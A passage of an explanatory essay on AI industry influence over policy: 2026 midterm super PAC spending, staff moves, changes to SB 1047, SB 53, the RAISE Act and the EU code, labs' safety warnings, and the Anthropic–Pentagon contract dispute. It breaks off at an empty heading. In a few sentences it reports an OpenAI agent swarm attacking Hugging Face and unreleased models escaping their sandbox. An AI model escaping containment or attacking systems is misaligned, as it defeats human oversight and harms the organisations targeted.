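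The general election went badly for both networks. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans that either network backed in close races also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

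Some of the larger figures for election money combine AI with crypto. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. But crypto accounted for $170 million of the $250 million, so these losses were mainly crypto's.

We also can't infer much about AI from the Democrats' victory. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters said the same of other issues, such as the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks admit that AI's effect on the results is unclear, even though their employer, the Center for AI Safety, campaigns for stronger AI safety measures and might have liked to credit the victory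 to support for them.

A super PAC can still influence legislators when its candidates lose. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White argues that much of the crypto committees' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the defeats have weakened it. The same could be true of AI. A state legislator who watched opponents spend $8.1 million against Bores might sponsor a different sort of bill. That influence would be very difficult to detect, because the bill the legislator would otherwise have sponsored would never be introduced.

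The money can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

### Staff moves and officials' investments

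People move between labs and governments. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), joined Anthropic in 2025. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, joined OpenAI, and the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. In the other direction, UK AISI recruited senior technical staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for a White House post on AI policy.

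If moves between labs and government were banned, governments would struggle to test frontier models because they couldn't hire people who have built them. The decisions officials made before or after moving are more informative than the moves themselves. Kelly's institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in August 2024. This is some evidence that it didn't favor Anthropic, her future employer, but it doesn't rule out a more general sympathy with the labs.

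Cédric O is a better example of what critics fear. As a French minister, he had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. Two experts independently told Wei and colleagues that after co-founding Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would exempt the company from the Act's requirements. This shows that the industry gained a well-connected advocate, but not whether he had favoured it in office, which is the part of the revolving door that would most directly corrupt a regulator.

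Officials can also own shares in the companies their policies affect. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto in 2025 while continuing to work at his investment firm. The White House granted him ethics waivers on the grounds that he had sold or was selling most of the holdings that posed a conflict, and that the rest were a small part of his wealth. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His public filings did not give the value of his remaining investments.

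Sacks replied that the newspaper had strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for part-time government advisers and that the job had cost him money. The defence is partly persuasive, because a count of 449 companies doesn't show how much he stood to gain, and many software companies now describe themselves as AI companies. But following the rules is a weak defence when officials have waived the usual restriction, and outsiders can't judge the size of a conflict without knowing the value of the shares.

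Even a serious conflict of interest would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because an official can favour his own investments without any effort by the industry.

### Four texts from draft to final

Legislation offers a better test than staff moves, because we can compare successive drafts.

| Text | Earlier version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | A new state agency for frontier models, and fines for unsafe practices before any harm | Amendments in August 2024 removed the agency and limited fines mostly to harm that had happened or was imminent; the governor vetoed the bill in September |
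| California, SB 53 | Yearly independent audits from 2030, in the July 2025 version | The legislature removed the audits before the governor signed the bill in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | The final deal removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents |
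| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess, in the first draft of November 2024 | The final code of July 2025 names four risks that everyone must assess, and discrimination is not among them |

All four cases moved in a direction that at least some labs wanted. That alone doesn't make them all capture, because they differ considerably in how the changes affected the public interest and in what caused them.

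We know more about who caused the changes to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, than about who changed almost any other proposed AI rule. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it, and asked them to drop the proposed new agency and focus on punishing labs whose carelessness had led to catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted several of these requests and said the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

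Anthropic asked for a change and got much of it, but people disagree about whether the public lost anything. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state might require the wrong ones. One reply is that a rule against catastrophes does more good if officials can enforce it before one happens. There was no agreed baseline to settle the argument.

We can't tell how much the labs' efforts contributed to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing. Either he had changed his mind or the size threshold was never his main objection. The labs had lobbied hard for a veto, but Nancy Pelosi, several other members of Congress from California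 and some academics had also opposed the bill.

Changes to California's SB 53 can be compared with expert advice. After vetoing an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included third-party assessment, so removing the audit requirement from SB 53 moved the bill away from their advice. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat labs that had made certain federal or European commitments as already complying with California's rules, and Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. However, it isn't clear which company, if any, got the audits removed. Cost and a shortage of qualified auditors are also plausible reasons.

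New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. Technology companies and investors had urged her to weaken or reject it. The final version is plainly easier on the labs than the elected legislature's text, which is a reasonable baseline.

There is also a public-interest case for the changes. Hochul wanted New York's law to resemble California's, which makes compliance simpler and gives Congress a model to copy. The deal also created an oversight office. Bores, who had no obvious reason to flatter the industry, welcomed it. If this was capture, it was weak capture, since New York still gained oversight. Leading the Future's later campaign against Bores suggests that its donors weren't satisfied with the result.

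The European Union's code of practice gives labs a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, with about a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues argue that the drafters weakened the code at every stage until protections for human rights became optional.

This is the clearest baseline of the four, because the Act's stated aim is a high level of protection of fundamental rights, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to them. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the drafters held dedicated workshops with model developers, while other participants had far less access. This is evidence that the developers had an opportunity to influence the text. To show that they caused the change, one would want to know what they requested in those workshops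 and how the drafters responded.

There are other possible explanations. Researchers have better tests for whether a model can help someone build a weapon than for whether it will cause discrimination across a society, so drafters might have dropped the duty concerning discrimination because they didn't know how labs could carry it out. The US government was also pressing the EU to soften its rules. Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it went further than the Act, which suggests that companies didn't write it for themselves. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it.

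The European code and New York's law come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, but in both cases the evidence falls short of showing that industry caused the outcome. For SB 1047 the evidence does show this, at least for the amendments, but people who want safe AI can reasonably disagree about whether the amendments made the bill worse.

### The campaign to override state laws

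A company that dislikes state laws can fight each one separately or ask the federal government to override them all, which lawyers call pre-emption. OpenAI asked for pre-emption in March 2025, in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the measure, calling it too blunt. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

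There are good arguments for having one national law, since fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow and might contradict each other. But the House bill offered nothing in place of the state laws it would have suspended, so it is much easier to argue that it went against the public interest than to argue the same of a federal law with strong safeguards. The industry's lobbying is also well documented. But Congress rejected the proposal, so the lobbying didn't change policy and doesn't count as capture, even if the proposal was bad.

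President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that Sacks had championed. In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state AI regulation, which overstates what a president can do. The order moved policy towards what many in the industry wanted, but Trump's advisers included people who had opposed AI regulation long before they took office, so the labs may have had little persuading to do. The calls that stopped a draft executive order in May 2026, which a later section covers, are more direct evidence of access.

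The midterms have probably made a weak national law less likely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely now that Democrats control Congress. If he is right, companies that wanted the federal government to override state laws may get a stricter national law than they hoped for.

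### When labs lobby against each other

A serious reply to the critics is that there is no single AI industry to capture regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI took different sides on SB 1047 and on pre-emption, and OpenAI's president and Anthropic helped fund opposing sides in the midterms. A legislator who hears from both companies will learn about weaknesses in each one's argument that it would not have volunteered.

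Ball adds that large technology companies have rarely lobbied for new regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. He also expects schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies to lobby any central AI regulator, because AI threatens their interests. Some are well organised and have long experience of lobbying. A regulator that gave in to them might be too strict with AI labs, and would serve the public interest no better than one that gave in to the labs.

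This reply works well against the claim that the labs have jointly captured American AI policy. It works less well against narrower claims, because one faction can still win rules that suit it. An expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies might like to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, which requires large labs to publish one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks too, so the requirement gave Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals. But whenever a lab supports a rule it already follows, the question of whether the rule gives it an advantage deserves an answer.

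Competing labs can also want the same changes to a bill. On SB 1047, Anthropic was the large lab most open to regulation, yet it still asked California to give up most enforcement before harm occurred. A company that opposed the whole bill would have had little reason to object to that change. Labs have every reason to expose a clause that helps only a competitor, but objections to a clause that lowers fines for all of them will have to come from outside the industry.

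## Are labs' warnings of danger sincere, marketing, or a bid to block rivals?

Labs also influence how they are regulated by warning that their own products are dangerous. Some critics think these warnings are advertising, and others think the labs want rules that their rivals can't afford to follow. The warnings may also be sincere. More than one explanation can be true of the same company, since a chief executive who fears the technology may still propose the remedy that suits the company best.

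### How a warning can help the company that gives it

A model that can find a way into a bank's computers can probably help the bank's own programmers too, so a warning about its hacking ability also advertises its usefulness for programming. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. The disclosure was good publicity, and the cryptographers' response suggests it was also a useful warning.

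Companies can present the same development as a danger or an achievement. One example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited it for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress to put a speed limit on it.

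Talking about danger can also reassure buyers, who may trust a supplier that seems to take the risks seriously. Amodei acknowledges part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, safety measures bring some commercial benefit, so we can't assume that every one is a sacrifice.

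Investors may interpret a warning that AI could soon escape human control as a forecast of enormous sales. Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers as partly "a positioning statement". But a company that sells shares to the public must disclose serious risks, so it has a legal reason to mention dangers even if they deter investors.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83. They rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). We can't tell from one morning's price what investors thought of the delay. The announcement also came too late to raise the listing price.

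A lab that convinces legislators of a danger can ask them to require audits, security staff and paperwork that its smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam or fake news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers accused the company of hype. Newspapers had given GPT-2 far more attention than a research model usually gets, and a few months after the announcement Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

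OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 could also have been sincere. The company wasn't selling the model, and it said it wanted to try out a cautious way of releasing models before caution became urgent. The danger turned out to be small, but that doesn't mean the precaution was unreasonable.

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. He also supported safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules shouldn't burden smaller companies. Eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. In May 2025 he told another group of senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

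Anthropic went further than OpenAI had with GPT-2 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It limited access to selected organisations, which were to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software, and said the model was too good at exploiting such weaknesses for general release. This time the lab had a product that many customers would have paid for. On the other hand, the restriction made the model famous, and some of the organisations with early access were large companies whose business Anthropic wanted. (A later section considers the claim that this publicity helped to invite export controls in June.)

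### What the labs now ask for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September. He had not supported the proposals for a pause in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the models of the time about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought companies should slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

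The argument about 2023 is plausible, but the change of mind was also convenient for Anthropic, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023 and was one of the leaders by 2026. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He admitted that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

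He proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

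Part 2, published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally;
- testing and audits;
- outside evaluators who work inside the labs;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit, the most unusual of these, would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, and quote him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

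The request is surprising from a company whose models had been under export controls in June. It may mean that Amodei fears unsafe AI more than he fears officials. But Anthropic might also prefer a statute with fixed criteria to another sudden order, so the request is not clearly against its interests.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each new threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In their view, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

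OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. The score is easy to calculate and hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the text, but it doesn't measure danger directly. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do, because after models learn to predict text, labs train them further and connect them to different tools.

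Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the memo, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since having to prove safeguards at each threshold would be a real limit if someone enforced it. But without a stated threshold or an enforcer, the proposal commits OpenAI to very little.

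Other companies were vaguer still. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said there was no way forward without regulation. Only Amodei had proposed anything close to the text of a law, although VandeHei and Allen present the companies as begging for strict limits.

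### Would the rules crush smaller companies?

David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argues that a big lab can spread the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits over a single family of models, but that these requirements would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building.

His objection depends on where the law sets its threshold. In October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he criticised a bill in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual computer calculations). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations,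 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

A rough calculation supports him. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, while 10²⁷ cost about $1.4 billion. Staff and failed experiments would add to both figures. Even so, many start-ups with rich investors can raise $14 million, and the number will grow as computing gets cheaper.

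The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, set when 10²⁵ operations marked the frontier, so the number doesn't prove that Anthropic wants to hurt start-ups. Legislators could raise the federal bill's threshold to 10²⁶ or exempt companies with low revenue. California's SB 53 does both, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that exceed 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed that law, and its response to similar changes in the federal bill would be a good test of Sacks's accusation.

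Exempting small companies also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen point out that AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The two standard replies to Sacks are that the rules would spare small firms and that small models are dangerous too. These replies undermine each other, because the more seriously legislators take the danger from small models, the fewer small firms they can exempt.

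### Why don't the labs just slow down?

Sacks made a different argument in September, after Amodei's first essay. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, and that the easiest way for them not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", which they didn't need permission to do. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

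He is right that any lab may lawfully slow down on its own, but one lab's restraint doesn't bind its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each decide whether to slow down. Each slowdown makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 to each lab. A lab that slows down alone also loses 3 in business to the other.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
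| **Lab A keeps going** | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever the other does, A and B each get 1 more by keeping going. Both therefore keep going and get 0, although each would get 4 if both slowed down.

If each slowdown were worth more than 3 to the lab that made it, the lab would slow down whatever its rival did. So Sacks could answer that a lab that really expected a catastrophe would stop. But the 2 measures how much one lab's slowdown reduces the danger, which may be small even when the danger is enormous, because the other labs continue. So a lab's failure to stop doesn't show that its warnings are false, since the lab may only doubt that stopping alone would help.

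Sacks's advice to "agree" runs into antitrust law. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* notes that an industry-wide slowdown could face antitrust challenges. Competitors who jointly hold back a product usually raise prices, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Labs could slow down separately and hope the others followed, but promising each other to do so would be legally risky.

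Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption. Sacks's worry about a cartel applies to any such exemption. If labs may discuss when to release models, they may find it easy to discuss prices too, and a joint delay would let each lab keep selling its older models without fear of better ones from rivals. The companies most likely to lose are customers and newcomers, which would not normally take part in these discussions.

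A narrow exemption could cover only safety standards and require labs to publish what they agreed. But if Congress is willing to legislate, it could set the waiting period itself. Labs then wouldn't have to negotiate with each other, so this would solve the problem of unilateral restraint with less risk of a cartel. Whatever his motives, Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit is better on this point than a private agreement.

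Part 2 also responds to Sacks on liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that compliance with AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that the country needs both regulation and liability. A lab that wanted an approval process mainly for protection from lawsuits would not have taken this position.

### Are the warnings a response to Chinese competition?

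Other critics see the calls for regulation as a response to cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without paying an American lab. If these models are only months behind the best American ones, many customers will wonder why they should pay more.

A slowdown would be an odd response to this competition, because it would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Control over releases is a more plausible way to block rivals, since it might stop American cloud companies from offering models that hadn't passed the required tests. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz counts three bills on these controls that Amodei supports. The controls hinder Anthropic's rivals and put almost no burden on Anthropic.

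Of his proposals, export controls therefore best fit the theory that he wants to block competitors. His stated reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He was calling for tight controls before the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap model in late January 2025, so fear of competition from that model can't have been his original motive, though it could have strengthened his support for them.

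### What each explanation predicts

We have done little guessing so far about anyone's state of mind, which is probably wise. The three explanations lead us to expect different behavior from a lab.

| If the warnings are mainly... | Does the lab accept costs before its rivals do? | Does it support rules that bind itself most? | Does it keep its position when it becomes expensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
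| Sincere | Yes, up to the point where acting alone seems useless | Yes | Usually |
| Marketing | Only if the cost is small or the publicity is good | It prefers vague principles to specific rules | No |
| A bid to block rivals | No, it wants the law to impose costs on others | No, it wants rules that hurt others more | Only while its rivals suffer more |

The table simplifies how real companies behave. In particular, a lab whose customers value safety might accept large costs for the sake of its reputation.

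### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training (the first and usually longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and that no safety incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

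Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. These are real sacrifices, and a company that only wanted publicity could have gotten it with smaller ones.

Still, some of the effort helps Anthropic directly. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, as any company with valuable secrets should. Outsiders also have little way to check whether the next model would otherwise have been ready for training in November.

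The waiting period is less impressive. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. We would expect this both from a lab that fears falling behind if it waits alone and from one that wants credit for a token gesture. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer, so we will learn more from its length in a year than we did from the announcement.

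Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, proposed a much tougher test in June, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that if the lab with the top model wants to slow AI's self-improvement, it should bar itself from using that model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard accused Anthropic of doing the opposite, by using its best model for this research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He doesn't want a slowdown himself, so he was testing Anthropic's consistency. His plan would not stop rivals from reaching and then passing the frontier, but he identified a weakness in Anthropic's position at the time, which the 14-day wait only partly fixes.

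A leading lab could benefit from a mandatory waiting period that also binds it, depending on how Congress writes the rule. If every lab must wait 75 days, the leader keeps its advantage. If only a model that advances the frontier triggers the wait, a lab 90 days behind could close most of the gap while the leader waits. Anthropic wrote its own 14-day rule the second way. A federal law on the same pattern would be hard to explain as an attempt to protect the leader.

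Amodei has also turned down protections that a self-interested lab would want. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to give up most enforcement before harm occurred, but Amodei now wants officials to be able to stop a model in advance. The company has become stricter on this question while its business has grown.

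Anthropic's record on keeping promises is more mixed. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge in its safety policy not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping on its own would not help if competitors continued. That may be right, but the company still gave up its best-known promise just as it was becoming expensive to keep. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei about both state laws and liability, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

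### OpenAI's record

OpenAI has also made sacrifices, and it paused training before Anthropic did. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that the company had stopped its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The November memo mentions a September pause, also after an escape, "at a real competitive cost".

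OpenAI had stronger reasons to pause than Anthropic, because something had already gone wrong. It may also have had less to lose by slowing down in September. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that while Altman was discussing a joint pause with staff, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage makes the pause weaker evidence of sacrifice, though it doesn't show that the safety concern was false.

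The state bills are a harder test of sincerity, because they would have imposed specific duties on labs that had supported regulation in general terms. A year after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would not have required a licence. Its 2025 request that Washington override state laws could reflect a consistent preference for national rules. However, Altman's May 2025 remark about prior approval concerned national policy, and is hard to reconcile with the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier.

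He may have changed his mind about the danger, and then again after the incidents of 2026. But OpenAI's support for regulation has so far been strongest when the rules were furthest from becoming law, as we would expect if the warnings were partly marketing. If Congress takes up a bill with thresholds and penalties in 2027, OpenAI could counter that impression by supporting it.

### Meta and the limits of the "blocking rivals" theory

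Meta has been more consistent. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and lobbied for the federal override of state AI laws. This consistency isn't evidence of good faith, since Meta gave up little by opposing regulation and stood to avoid a good deal of trouble. The tests apply to sceptics as well, because a lab that says the dangers are exaggerated also has a financial stake in the answer.

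Meta's opposition is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Sacks's theory. If safety rules mainly helped large companies by burdening start-ups, Meta should have welcomed them, because it is one of the richest companies in the world and could easily afford audits.

The theory that labs warn of danger to block rivals is more plausible if the rivals are companies that give their models away, as Meta did with Llama. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so a rule requiring developers to be able to shut down their models is much harder for open-weight developers of any size to meet than for Anthropic or OpenAI. Exempting small companies wouldn't remove the closed labs' advantage. To judge whether a safety rule protects closed labs from competition, legislators should therefore ask how it affects open-weight developers and whether the danger of downloadable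 models justifies any extra burden on them.

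## How have governments used contracts as leverage over labs?

Like any large customer, a government that buys a lab's models can press for better terms by threatening to buy elsewhere. But it can also restrict the lab's sales to others, investigate the lab, or stop supporting it abroad. Officials who can't get what they want as customers may be tempted to use these powers. Contracts can also give a lab leverage over the government, because an agency that relies on the lab's model may hesitate to punish the lab.

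The best-documented example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, so the government had to produce emails and memos that outsiders would not normally see.

### From negotiation to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms for two years. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

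That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He objected to using "lawful" as the limit on surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, agencies can buy some personal data from brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine it into a detailed record of someone's life. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

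On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was too important to lose, which conflicted with the first threat's premise that it was too dangerous for the Pentagon to use.

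Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth went further and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which barred them from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

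The Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others began ending their use of Claude within days. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it had been designated a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company.

The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who is now responsible for building an incident-warning system for labs. He wrote on 2 March that Anthropic had become an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

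### What rival labs accepted

xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its contract allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it had also secured limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and kept control of its own safety systems. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose.

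OpenAI's terms sound similar to Anthropic's, but they leave more to the government. OpenAI's published limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so the Pentagon could relax the limit by changing its policy. Amodei was an angry competitor when he told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but the dependence on Pentagon policy is a real weakness. The ban on domestic surveillance is harder to dismiss. If the Pentagon could accept that ban from OpenAI, it can't have objected to Anthropic's terms simply because a vendor wanted a limit in writing.

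### The rulings so far

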